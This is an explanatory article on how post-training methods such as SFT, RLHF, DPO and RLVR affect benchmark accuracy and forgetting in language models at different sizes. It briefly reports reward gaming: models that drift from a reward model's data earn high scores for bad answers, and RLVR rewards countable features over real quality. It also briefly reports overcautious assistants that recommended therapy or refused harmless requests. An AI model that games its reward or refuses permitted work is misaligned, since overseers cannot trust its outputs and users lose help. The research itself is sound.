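# Does post-training degrade large language models, and are larger models less affected?

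## What post-training changes and what would count as damage

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token, or piece of text, given the text so far. Developers build assistants in two stages. Pretraining fits the network to a very large body of text and yields a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Since at least 2022, researchers have found that assistants score below their own base models on some tests and tend to give similar answers when a prompt is repeated. How large is this degradation, and does it shrink as models grow to hundreds of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network)?

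The answers to both questions depend on what counts as damage, which is hard to define without knowing how each stage of training changes the model's probabilities.

### Pretraining and the base model

For a text made of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, pretraining adjusts the model $\pi_\theta$ to minimize

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \log \pi_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t),$$

averaged over the whole corpus. The sum is large whenever the model gave a low probability to the token that in fact came next. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, describe the resulting difficulty as an "objective mismatch": capturing the statistics of text is a different goal from doing what a user wants.

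If asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020, might respond with similar requests about gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, according to Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI (Axios, *An AI to follow instructions*, 2022). On a web page, the original request could easily be part of a list of such exercises, so more exercises are a likely continuation. The output is no evidence that GPT-3 lacked the facts about the Moon landing, because a simple explanation for a child was also a possible continuation, though not a probable one.

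### From demonstrations to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-step procedure that turned GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. Later recipes are mostly variations on this procedure.

The procedure begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also called instruction tuning when the examples are instructions. Contractors wrote example answers, and the training set had about 13,000 prompts. SFT uses the same loss as pretraining but on different text. For the Moon prompt, each update raises the probability of the next token in the contractor's answer, given the prompt and the words before it. Since probabilities sum to one, this lowers the probability of other continuations, such as the list of further exercises. Recipes often leave the prompt out of the loss. The one in *Rufus-Air* (2026), for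 example, masks system, user and tool text, so that only the assistant's tokens count.

Measures of quality can disagree even at this early step. Ouyang and colleagues' SFT models got worse at predicting held-out demonstrations after one pass through the data, but training for more passes, 16 in total, improved their human ratings.

Next comes reward modelling. Labelers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. A separate network, which started as a copy of the SFT model with its last layer removed, then learned to output one number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. Training fits these numbers so that the probability of people preferring answer A to answer B comes out as

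$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}.$$

A score gap of 1 therefore means a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. At this point, the assistant's output probabilities have not changed.

In the final step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own answers to the Moon prompt and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), then makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The model is now trained on text it wrote itself, whereas in SFT it was trained on text written by people. InstructGPT's answer to the prompt began "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

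### The objective and its penalty

RLHF does not maximize the reward alone. Its objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\right).$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}$ over answers that the trained model $\pi$ produces. It is zero when the trained and base models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as those probabilities diverge. The penalty subtracts β times this divergence from the reward, so a larger β keeps the trained model closer to its base.

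A toy case makes the effect visible. Suppose the base model gives two answers to the Moon prompt with equal probability, and the reward model scores one of them 0.2 higher. With β = 1 the best policy under the objective picks the better answer about 55% of the time. With β = 0.1 it does so about 88% of the time. With no penalty it does so always, although the reward model thinks the two answers nearly equal. (The figures come from the objective's exact solution, which multiplies each base probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales.)

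*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. First, a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so a model that drifts far from that data may get high scores for bad answers. Second, the penalty preserves variety and prevents mode collapse, in which nearly every sample is a version of one high-reward answer.

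In practice the protection is weaker than the formula suggests. The reference model in the penalty is usually the model at the start of reinforcement learning. For Ouyang and colleagues that was the SFT model, so their penalty did not protect against changes SFT had already made. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used a coefficient of only 0.001 and suggested the penalty might be unnecessary. With KL typically below 100, the penalty subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward, and a difference of 0.1 shifts a preference only from 50% to 52.5%. Raising the coefficient is not the obvious cure for lost abilities either. A footnote to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that mixing some of the original pretraining data into RLHF worked better.

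### Training without a learned reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. For the Moon prompt, a training example consists of a preferred answer $y_w$ (say, the plain one) and a rejected answer $y_l$ (a lecture on orbital mechanics). The loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

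where σ is the logistic function and β has the same role as before. Each update pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down, and pushes harder on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Only the difference between the two terms enters the loss. Both answers can therefore become less probable, as long as the rejected one falls further, and the freed probability then goes to answers that nobody compared.

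Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the learned reward with a program that checks answers. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Tülu 3*. They used a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and trained on about 30,000 prompts with mathematical answers or checkable constraints. Suppose a prompt asks for an account of the Moon landing that a child could follow, in exactly three sentences. No program can check whether a child would follow the account, but a program can count the sentences, so RLVR will make three-sentence answers more probable regardless of how well they explain the landing.

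The same β has a weaker effect when the reward is larger. A coefficient of 0.05 is small relative to a reward of 10 but large relative to a reward of 0.1, so values of β from different papers can't be compared directly. In their own experiments, Lambert and colleagues found, as expected, that lower β let the model move further from its starting point, and that more movement typically meant lower average scores across the whole test suite. Some runs of their 8-billion-parameter model reached 89.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, but these runs tended to do worse on other tests. The version they released scored 87.6% on GSM8K.

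Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model produces at least occasionally. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes a model that needed a short round of SFT on a few hundred well-formed examples before any of its attempts passed the checker.

Recipes now combine these stages in different orders. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) applies SFT, then DPO, then RLVR to a base model. The *Rufus-Air* recipe has eight stages and puts RLHF last, after six rounds of reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instruction following and tool use. According to *What Broke & Why*, work on reasoning and agents often omits preference training. The survey *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a general shift in reinforcement learning from fitting preferences toward building capability. Results about "post-training" from 2022 and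 2026 may therefore concern quite different procedures.

The starting point for post-training has changed too. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in midtraining, a 100-billion-token stage between the main pretraining run and what they call post-training. Their base model has already been trained on the assistant's format, so comparing it with the finished assistant probably misses part of the effect of such data.

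### Four things called damage

Suppose a developer releases a new assistant and users complain that it has got worse. They could mean at least four things.

The model may have lost the ability. For example, a user's old model could translate letters from Welsh, but the new one still gets them wrong after twenty attempts, however the user words the request and with or without sample translations in the prompt.

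The ability may also be present but harder to elicit (bring out by prompting or light training). For example, an assistant might split a restaurant bill incorrectly when it answers at once, but correctly when told to work through the items one at a time. It can still do the arithmetic, but the user has lost convenience, which matters in practice.

Changes in default behaviour are a separate category. For example, a user types the opening line of a bedtime story, expecting the next line, and the assistant comments on the style instead. The developer may have wanted this, since most users who write to an assistant want a reply. Other changes are unintended. Early RLHF models at Anthropic recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure, which Bai and colleagues attributed to too much optimization for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

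Finally, post-training may have narrowed the range of answers a model gives. For example, if twenty people ask for a kitten name, eighteen might get "Luna". Each answer is fine on its own, so a test that grades one answer at a time won't detect the loss of variety across answers.

Most studies measure benchmark scores and none of these directly. Ouyang and colleagues used the phrase "alignment tax" for the drop they saw after RLHF on tests of reading comprehension, commonsense completion and French-to-English translation. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF lowered scores in their small models but raised them in their large ones, and they called the increase an "alignment bonus". Both terms describe net changes. A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly both before and after training has an alignment tax of zero, but it may have lost eight correct answers (forgetting) and gained eight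 others (backward transfer).

Whether the damage shrinks with model size also depends on how it is measured. Each assistant has to be compared with a base model of the same size, because a large assistant will outscore a small one whatever post-training did to either. Even then, the answer can differ between points and percentages. If a large model falls from 80% to 76% and a small one from 40% to 37%, the large model loses more points (4 versus 3) but a smaller share of its original score (5% versus 7.5%).

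How seriously to take a drop turns largely on whether post-training writes new abilities into a model or mainly changes which of the old ones show. OpenAI held in 2022 that its training "unlocks" abilities which GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. If so little training cannot teach much, one might guess that it cannot erase much either, though the guess is not safe: overwriting may take less training than building did. The premise has also aged. Post-training took about nine of the 56 days that Ettinger and colleagues needed for their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. (That is elapsed time and includes repeated runs, so it is not a share of compute, but it is hardly a light finishing touch.)

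### Testing a base model against an assistant

A zero-shot test gives the model only the question, while a few-shot test puts several solved examples, called "shots", before it. Lambert and colleagues use zero shots for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and eight for GSM8K. In most of their tests they also wrap the prompt in a chat template, a set of fixed markers for where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins.

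Examples in the prompt matter much more to a base model than to an assistant, because they show the base model what kind of document it is continuing. An assistant can already infer this from the question. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, therefore tests base models few-shot and assistants zero-shot, because a base model that fails zero-shot may lack the knowledge or may only have misunderstood the format. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), few-shot examples raised the accuracy of the base version of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, by 20 to 54 percentage points, which closed much of the gap to the instruction-tuned version. However, at most 22% of the base model's answers came in the numbered steps that the experiment needed, so the two versions still could not be compared cleanly.

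Ouyang and colleagues had the same problem with GPT-3. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to the plain GPT-3 of equal size 85% of the time. Two of the researchers then spent an hour each looking for a prefix that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3 used the best prefix they found. So a better prompt provided a good part of the apparent benefit of post-training, and a longer search might have provided more.

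Using the same prompt for base and instruction-tuned models biases the comparison. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) gave both kinds of model identical text to complete, acknowledged that this could count against the instruction-tuned ones, and retested 21 of them with questions in their own templates. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) sensibly tailors the prompts, giving assistants a direct question and base models a statement to finish, but any difference in score could then come from the wording as well as the model. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) calls the direct comparison unfair because an instruction-tuned model has trained on large numbers of related tasks, while a base model sees only a handful of examples in its prompt.

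Including worked examples in the prompt can reverse the result. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models beat base models on GSM8K when the prompt contained worked examples. Without examples, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 32.7% below its base model. Part of that gap may come from decoding, since the base models used a method designed to bring out step-by-step reasoning and the instruction-tuned models used ordinary repeated sampling.

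A drop under a single prompt format is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost an ability. The evidence is much stronger if the drop persists with worked examples, the model's own template and repeated attempts. Prompt format nearly decided the result when Bai and colleagues measured gender bias. They had models complete sentences such as "The CEO was a", but their RLHF models were more than ten times less likely than plain language models to continue with a gendered word, and probabilities that small would have been too noisy to measure bias. After they reworded the sentences so that a gendered word came naturally to both kinds of model, the biases of the RLHF models correlated very strongly with those of the models they were trained from.

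## Benchmark accuracy before and after RLHF at different model sizes

### A prompt in place of training

The claim that large models have no alignment tax goes back to an experiment that involved no preference training. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested how far a prompt alone could make a base model behave like an assistant. Two of the researchers wrote 14 fictional conversations (about 4,600 words) in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. The team placed this "HHH prompt", for helpful, honest and harmless, before each test question and compared each model's scores with and without it. They tested seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times as large as the one before.

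Two of the tests, HumanEval and QuixBugs, were about programming. HumanEval asks for a Python function that matches a short description, and the team recast QuixBugs, a collection of small buggy programs, in the same form. They ran both tests on versions of their models with extra training on Python. The prompt made the smaller models significantly worse but the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters noticeably better.

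Askell and colleagues presumed that the prompt confused the small models. This is plausible, since several thousand words of conversation rarely precede a Python function. But the prompted models also saw each problem as a turn in a conversation between a human and an assistant, so either the prompt or this format could have hurt the small models.

On Lambada, where a model has to supply the last word of a passage, the prompt reduced accuracy slightly, and the loss did not depend significantly on model size. Formatting choices changed Lambada scores much more than the prompt did, so I would treat this loss as weak evidence either way. Still, the coding result did not carry over to the one language test the team ran in the same way.

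The team also trained the effect of the prompt into the models, so that it no longer took up space in the input. If $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is ordinary text and $p_0$ is the original model, this training minimizes

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\right).$$

In what Askell and colleagues called context distillation, a new model learns to predict, without the prompt, what the old model would have predicted with it. This differs from fine-tuning on the text of the prompt. If the prompt $C$ is the list of numbers from 1 to 63, a model fine-tuned on $C$ learns that such lists are common, whereas a model distilled from $C$ predicts that the next number is 64. Context distillation also slightly reduced accuracy on Lambada.

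Neither method changes a model very much, and Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive interventions might still have a cost.

### Losses in InstructGPT

RLHF is a more intensive intervention. In March 2022, Ouyang and colleagues published scores for GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters before and after it. Their tests included SQuADv2 and QuAC, which consist of questions about a passage; DROP, which adds counting and arithmetic; and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description. Each cell below gives the few-shot score for GPT-3, then after plain RLHF, then after a modified RLHF called PPO-ptx.

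| Test | 1.3 billion | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 58.9 → 48.1 → 58.3 | 62.3 → 52.3 → 63.8 | 69.8 → 52.0 → 69.9 |
| DROP | 25.4 → 21.6 → 23.9 | 30.1 → 27.1 → 29.4 | 35.3 → 27.8 → 33.3 |
| QuAC | 36.0 → 31.8 → 39.4 | 41.8 → 40.6 → 42.4 | 45.4 → 36.0 → 47.0 |
| French to English | 31.4 → 21.7 → 27.7 | 35.5 → 30.0 → 33.6 | 39.9 → 26.6 → 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 55.0 → 53.0 → 55.9 | 67.7 → 67.1 → 69.4 | 79.1 → 75.9 → 82.0 |

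Plain RLHF lowered all three models' scores on all five tests. The 175-billion-parameter model lost the most on every test, both in points and as a share of its original score. On SQuADv2, for example, it lost 17.8 points, compared with 10.8 for the smallest model. This is the opposite of what the no-tax claim predicts. However, the middle model lost the least on every test, so the loss did not grow steadily with size.

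The runs also differed in tuning as well as size. Because compute was limited, Ouyang and colleagues tried only two learning rates on the largest model, but scanned a range on the smaller ones. Worse tuning may therefore explain some of the largest model's larger accuracy losses.

Some of the tax might also come from the scoring method. HellaSwag uses accuracy, but the three question-answering tests use F1, which measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and a reference answer. In one DROP example, the correct answer is "25 to 44". A model that replied "The second largest group was 25 to 44" would be right but would score only about 60 out of 100, because most of its words are not in the reference. Assistants tend to write full sentences, so they may lose points for wordiness. This seems less likely for the scores in the table, since the examples in a few-shot prompt show the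 model how short an answer should be. Without examples, the largest model's loss on DROP was 14.5 points instead of 7.5, which is consistent with format accounting for part of the zero-shot tax.

Plain RLHF improved scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When prompts included example questions and answers, it raised the share of answers that an automatic judge rated both true and informative from 25% to 75% in the largest model and from 19% to 52% in the smallest. The largest model therefore gained more on truthfulness than the smallest, though it also had the biggest losses on reading and translation.

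With supervised fine-tuning alone, by contrast, few-shot losses on SQuADv2 shrank with model size, from 12.2 points in the smallest model to 8.4 in the middle one and 3.9 in the largest, and the two larger models lost nothing on DROP. (RLHF started from different fine-tuned models, which had fewer passes through the demonstrations and some pretraining text mixed in.) This trend depends on the prompt, since with no examples the largest SFT model lost 11.7 points on DROP and the smallest lost 4.4.

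### How PPO-ptx reduced the tax

Ouyang and colleagues' remedy keeps the reward and the KL penalty and adds a third term to the RLHF objective:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining}}\left[\log \pi(x)\right].$$

The new term is the pretraining objective, applied to text drawn at random from GPT-3's original training data. For each small batch, the algorithm computes one gradient from the rewarded answers and another from the pretraining text, multiplies the second by γ = 27.8, and adds the two. If the changes that raise the reward fastest would also make the model worse at predicting French web pages, for example, the pretraining gradient counteracts them.

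The KL penalty offers less protection here, because it only compares the two models on answers to the reinforcement learning prompts, which were over 96% English. With the smallest model, Ouyang and colleagues tried coefficients up to 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, and used GPT-3 itself as the reference. The scores on SQuADv2 and DROP did not recover, and the reward dropped significantly.

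PPO-ptx uses eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement learning episode. This doubled the training time, but the total was still small compared with pretraining. Labelers liked PPO-ptx's answers about as much as plain RLHF's, and the same γ, the weight on the pretraining loss, seemed to work at all three model sizes.

With examples in the prompt, PPO-ptx removed most of the loss in accuracy, and its models scored higher than GPT-3 on QuAC and HellaSwag. But PPO-ptx trained on about two million additional pretraining examples, which might have improved GPT-3 too. Without examples in the prompt, the largest PPO-ptx model still scored 15.2 on DROP, compared with 27.5 for GPT-3. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the smallest model for twice as long, its scores on SQuADv2 and DROP fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below.

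### Anthropic's seven sizes

A month after InstructGPT, Bai and colleagues reported that RLHF improved large models. Their models had the same seven sizes and design as those in the prompting study. They began reinforcement learning from the context-distilled version of each model, with no supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and no pretraining text mixed in. The reward came from preference models trained on crowdworkers' choices. The crowdworkers chatted with an assistant and picked the more helpful of two replies. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply.

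The team then averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks:

- MMLU, the set of exam questions described earlier
- Lambada
- HellaSwag
- OpenBookQA, elementary science questions that combine a known fact with common sense
- ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, two sets of school science questions that count as separate benchmarks
- TriviaQA, general knowledge questions.

RLHF lowered zero-shot accuracy in the small models, a loss that Bai and colleagues describe as "severe". At 13 and 52 billion parameters, zero-shot accuracy rose on every benchmark except TriviaQA, and few-shot accuracy stayed the same. Bai and colleagues put the change from loss to gain at about 10 billion parameters, but the next model below 13 billion had 2.7 billion, so the change could lie anywhere between those sizes.

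RLHF probably raised the large models' zero-shot scores by giving them much the same help as examples in a prompt do. That would explain why their few-shot scores did not change, since those prompts already contained examples. If RLHF had taught the models new facts or better reasoning, their few-shot scores should have risen too.

Plain RLHF raised the accuracy of Ouyang and colleagues' smallest model on SST when the prompt had no examples, but lowered it when the prompt had 15. SST tests whether a model can tell if a film review is positive or negative. Without examples, GPT-3 scored 59.2% and the RLHF model 81.7%, a gain of 22.5 points. With 15 examples, GPT-3 scored 84.2% and the RLHF model 79.4%, a loss of 4.8 points. The effect was milder in Bai and colleagues' large models, where the gain from RLHF disappeared with examples in the prompt but did not become a loss.

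I still think this is a good result for the large models. Most users don't write worked examples, so a better zero-shot score is useful, and the few-shot scores are evidence that the models gained it without losing ability, at least on average and on these tests.

The same pattern appeared in programming. Bai and colleagues applied their usual RLHF to models with extra Python training, although the feedback data contained hardly any code. RLHF lowered the small models' scores on HumanEval and raised the large models' scores. The 3-billion-parameter model is missing from this comparison because its training was unstable, so there is no data between about 0.8 and 13 billion parameters, where the effect switches from negative to positive.

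RLHF makes a model's samples less varied, so the best sampling settings for a base model may not suit the RLHF model. To allow for this, the team tried ten combinations of settings on the 52-billion-parameter models and kept the best score for each. They measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, for k up to 100. The RLHF model scored higher than the base model at every k.

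Bai and colleagues call the gains modest, and their base code model did slightly better than the RLHF model when given a suitable prompt with a couple of code examples. When the prompt contained buggy code, which usually lowers scores, the RLHF models did no better than the models they started from. Askell and colleagues had already found losses in small models and gains in large ones on HumanEval using only a prompt. The split between small and large models can therefore appear without RLHF, and it may partly reflect how well a model handles being addressed as an assistant.

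HellaSwag is the only one of the seven benchmarks that Ouyang and colleagues also used, and the two teams' results on it conflict. RLHF raised the zero-shot accuracy of Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model, but plain RLHF lowered that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 78.1% to 74.3%. The teams used different feedback, reward models of different sizes and different ways of presenting the options, so it's hard to say which difference was responsible. But a model's size alone clearly doesn't determine whether RLHF lowers its accuracy. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that their feedback came from 52-billion-parameter models and that their multiple-choice format favoured large models, and either could have exaggerated the trend.

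### GPT-4's exam scores

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after RLHF on 28 sets of multiple-choice exam questions, including the American law school admission test, medical questions and three sommelier exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the model's ability on exams comes mainly from pretraining and that RLHF does not significantly affect it.

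Scores on individual exams changed much more than the average. RLHF raised the score on 13 exams and lowered it on 15. Chemistry went from 58.3% to 71.7%, while microeconomics went from 90.0% to 76.7%. Much of this is probably noise, as the microeconomics exam has only 30 questions and the drop is four questions. The larger exams are more informative, but their scores also moved in both directions. The score fell by 3.2 points on 1,080 medical questions and rose by about two to three points on the sommelier exams, which have nearly 1,000 questions in total. If every question is weighted equally, the base model answers roughly eight more correctly out of more than 3,300, which is still a negligible difference.

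The prompts contained worked examples with explanations, and GPT-4 wrote its own explanation before choosing an answer. The comparison is therefore closest to Bai and colleagues' few-shot tests, and its results agree with theirs. OpenAI did not compare the two models on free-response questions, because its way of sampling those answers probably favours a model that follows instructions. The decision is reasonable, but it leaves out tests where the model has to write the answer itself, which is where InstructGPT lost the most. The exam averages also don't measure calibration, which RLHF made worse.

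OpenAI disclosed neither GPT-4's size nor the details of its training. The GPT-4 result is consistent with the view that large models lose no accuracy in RLHF, but because it covers only one model, it can't show that a smaller GPT-4 would have lost any. OpenAI may also have mixed in pretraining text, as it did for InstructGPT, in which case the training method may explain the result more than the model's size does.

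### The case for a negative alignment tax

On the usual definition, the best possible alignment tax is zero, which means an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the tax can be negative because some alignment methods make a system more capable. If so, competition would favour safety, since even a developer with no interest in safety would want to use such methods.

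The essay uses RLHF as its main example. The essay cites Bai and colleagues' results, notes that GPT-4 is more useful than its base model, and points out that all the leading companies adopted RLHF, probably for commercial reasons.

I'm not convinced that the GPT-4 example supports the claim about capability. GPT-4 is more useful than its base model, but the two were equally accurate on OpenAI's exams. Commercial adoption is ambiguous too, because companies would pay for a model that answers questions without a carefully written prompt, even if a skilled user could get equally good answers from the base model.

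The essay also claims that alignment has made virtually all frontier models more capable, but the measurements behind the size trend are much narrower. The shift from lower benchmark scores after RLHF in smaller models to higher scores in larger ones comes from one company's model family, in which only two of seven sizes improved. The prompting study used models of the same design, so it is not independent confirmation. GPT-3 adds three sizes, and the largest had the biggest drop in scores under plain RLHF. GPT-4 adds one model of unknown size.

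One commenter on the essay argued that the base model is the wrong comparison, and that a fairer one would be a model trained by the same method to be helpful but not harmless. Such a model would answer requests that the harmless one refuses, so harmlessness would still carry a positive tax. The reply was that GPT-4 differs from its base model in much more than refusals, which is true but doesn't address the comparison the commenter proposed.

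Bai and colleagues have some relevant evidence, though it concerns their preference models and not the assistants themselves. When they gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training, accuracy at predicting which reply people found more helpful fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and by only 1.5% in the largest.

Another commenter argued that alignment has an opportunity cost, even when it raises capability a bit, if the company could have gained more capability by spending the same money elsewhere. The essay's defenders replied that alignment methods might sometimes be the cheapest way to gain a particular capability. This is possible, but none of the experiments above compared RLHF with other ways to spend the same budget.

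Another objection was that even if a method makes today's models more useful, a safe version of some far more advanced AI may still be harder to build than a dangerous one. The essay's defenders accepted this. The objection is consistent with the benchmark results, but it makes an alignment bonus on HellaSwag or HumanEval weak evidence that much more capable systems will be safe.

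## How much current models forget, and whether size reduces it

A benchmark average shows only the net effect of forgetting and backward transfer. If a model forgets the tenth US president but learns the eleventh, its average stays the same, even though it can no longer help a user who asks about the tenth. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore compared models' answers to each question before and after training.

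### Counting lost and gained answers

Let $F$ be the share of questions that went from right to wrong (forgetting) and $BT$ the share that went from wrong to right (backward transfer). The change in accuracy is then $BT - F$.

The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was only about 1.5 points more accurate than the base version on Harmon and colleagues' tests. But between the two versions, answers changed from wrong to right on 8.2% of the questions and from right to wrong on 6.7%.

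Both of those figures include a correction for guessing. The tests were multiple-choice, so a model may get a question right by luck before training and wrong by bad luck afterwards, without having forgotten anything. The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks at random among $k$ options. If its accuracy is $\bar{a}$, the wrong answers make up a share $1-\bar{a}$ of all questions, and for every $k-1$ wrong guesses there should be one lucky one. Lucky guesses are then a share $(1-\bar{a})/(k-1)$ of all questions. Some of them will turn out wrong after training, which gives

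$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-\bar{a}_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar{a}_{\text{after}}).$$

The corrected figure is $F - F_{\text{chance}}$, or zero if that is negative.

For example, suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on questions with four options, and raw forgetting is 10%. The model got 20% of the questions wrong before training, so it guessed correctly on about 6.7% of all questions. After training it gets 30% of all questions wrong, and 30% of 6.7% is 2%. Subtracting this from raw forgetting gives a corrected figure of 8%. Harmon and colleagues use the same example but put the result at "about 6%", which doesn't follow from their formula.

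The formula may also correct too little. It assumes that a lucky guess is no more likely than any other correct answer to be wrong later. But if the model is still guessing on the questions it first got right by luck, it will miss three-quarters of them, not 30%. The chance term would then be 5%, leaving only 5% as real forgetting. However, models often repeat the same wrong answer instead of picking at random, which makes accidental changes rarer.

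The results for INTELLECT-2, a model in the study with 32 billion parameters, roughly indicate how much noise remains. Harmon and colleagues think a further round of reinforcement learning left the model largely unchanged, but it still showed 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% backward transfer. Differences of a point or so between large models may therefore be noise. There is no similar check for the small models, but their answers probably vary more from one sample to the next, so noise may account for more of their measured forgetting.

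### Losses by training stage and subject

Harmon and colleagues tested almost 30 combinations of model and training on 12 public benchmarks. They prompted base models with worked examples that showed the answer format, but gave post-trained models only the question and an instruction to reason step by step.

Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, 6.7% to 8.5% in the general Qwen2.5 models and 10.8% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Training a base model directly on long written-out reasoning caused similar losses but larger gains. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-32B, lost 5.4% and gained 10.3%. In mathematics it lost 1.5% and gained 22.5%.

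Part of the mathematical gain may come from the prompts. Seven of the nine tests in the mathematics group are parts of MMLU, where the base models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The post-trained models wrote out theirs, which usually helps with mathematics. This difference would inflate the gains from post-training and could hide some losses.

The effect of reasoning training on models that were already assistants depended on the amount of training and the data used. The s1.1 models, trained lightly on a small dataset, lost little and gained little. At 32 billion parameters, for example, s1.1 lost 3.9% and gained 6.2%. Heavier training gave very mixed results. OpenMath2, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, lost 28.8% of all questions and gained only 4.2%. It had known the answers to about 54.5% beforehand, so it lost more than half of what it knew, at least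 as measured by this test.

Forgetting was also uneven across subjects. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B lost about 15% in the groups labelled "culture" and "knowledge", but less than 5% in mathematics, logic and science. This is weak evidence that post-training erases facts and leaves reasoning intact, because of what the first two groups test. The culture group contains just two tasks, one about whether statements about sport are plausible and one about film recommendations. The knowledge group includes counting objects and answering questions about short stories. The liberal arts group, which covers history, law, geography and philosophy, is a broader test of factual knowledge, and the same model lost only 5.3% there.

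Some of the measured forgetting probably came from how models answered rather than from lost knowledge. One code model followed its answer to a question about a US president with program code, which made the answer hard to extract. Models trained to reason about code sometimes gave a number when the test required a letter. The mathematics version of Qwen2.5-7B lost 21.4%, partly because it didn't follow the prompt and sometimes produced random text in several languages. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish a forgotten fact from one that the model failed to express in the required form.

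### Forgetting in larger Qwen models

The Qwen2.5 family provides the study's best comparison of sizes, because the same company trained four sizes in similar ways. The table gives forgetting as a percentage of all questions. The figure in brackets is that percentage divided by the share of questions the model answered correctly before the training stage, excluding lucky guesses.

| Training | 3 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
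|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning of the general model | 8.5 (17%) | 8.2 (14%) | 8.0 (11%) | 6.7 (9%) |
| Instruction tuning of the code model | 13.0 (27%) | 10.9 (19%) | 8.9 (13%) | 8.4 (12%) |
| Further pretraining on code | 6.8 (13%) | 7.6 (13%) | 8.0 (11%) | 6.4 (9%) |
| Light reasoning training (s1.1) | – | 7.7 (12%) | 5.3 (7%) | 3.9 (5%) |

Forgetting after instruction tuning fell only slightly with size in the general models, from 8.5% to 6.7% of all questions. That drop is not much larger than the change in INTELLECT-2. Further pretraining on code isn't post-training in the usual sense, but it is a useful comparison. Forgetting after that training rose with size before falling at 32 billion parameters. Harmon and colleagues describe this pattern as a reduction with size, which somewhat overstates it.

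The trend is much clearer in the bracketed figures. The 32-billion-parameter general model lost about 9% of its correct answers, and the 3-billion-parameter model lost about 17%. The larger model started with more correct answers but lost fewer of them. The same holds in every row of the table, although noise in the small models' answers could exaggerate the difference.

The trend doesn't hold for every subject. In logic, forgetting after instruction tuning of the general models fell steadily with model size, from 10.9% to 4.6% of questions. In the small culture group, it was 11.7% in the smallest model and 15.2% in the largest. In the knowledge group, it rose from 6.8% to 23.4% at 14 billion parameters, then fell to 15.3%.

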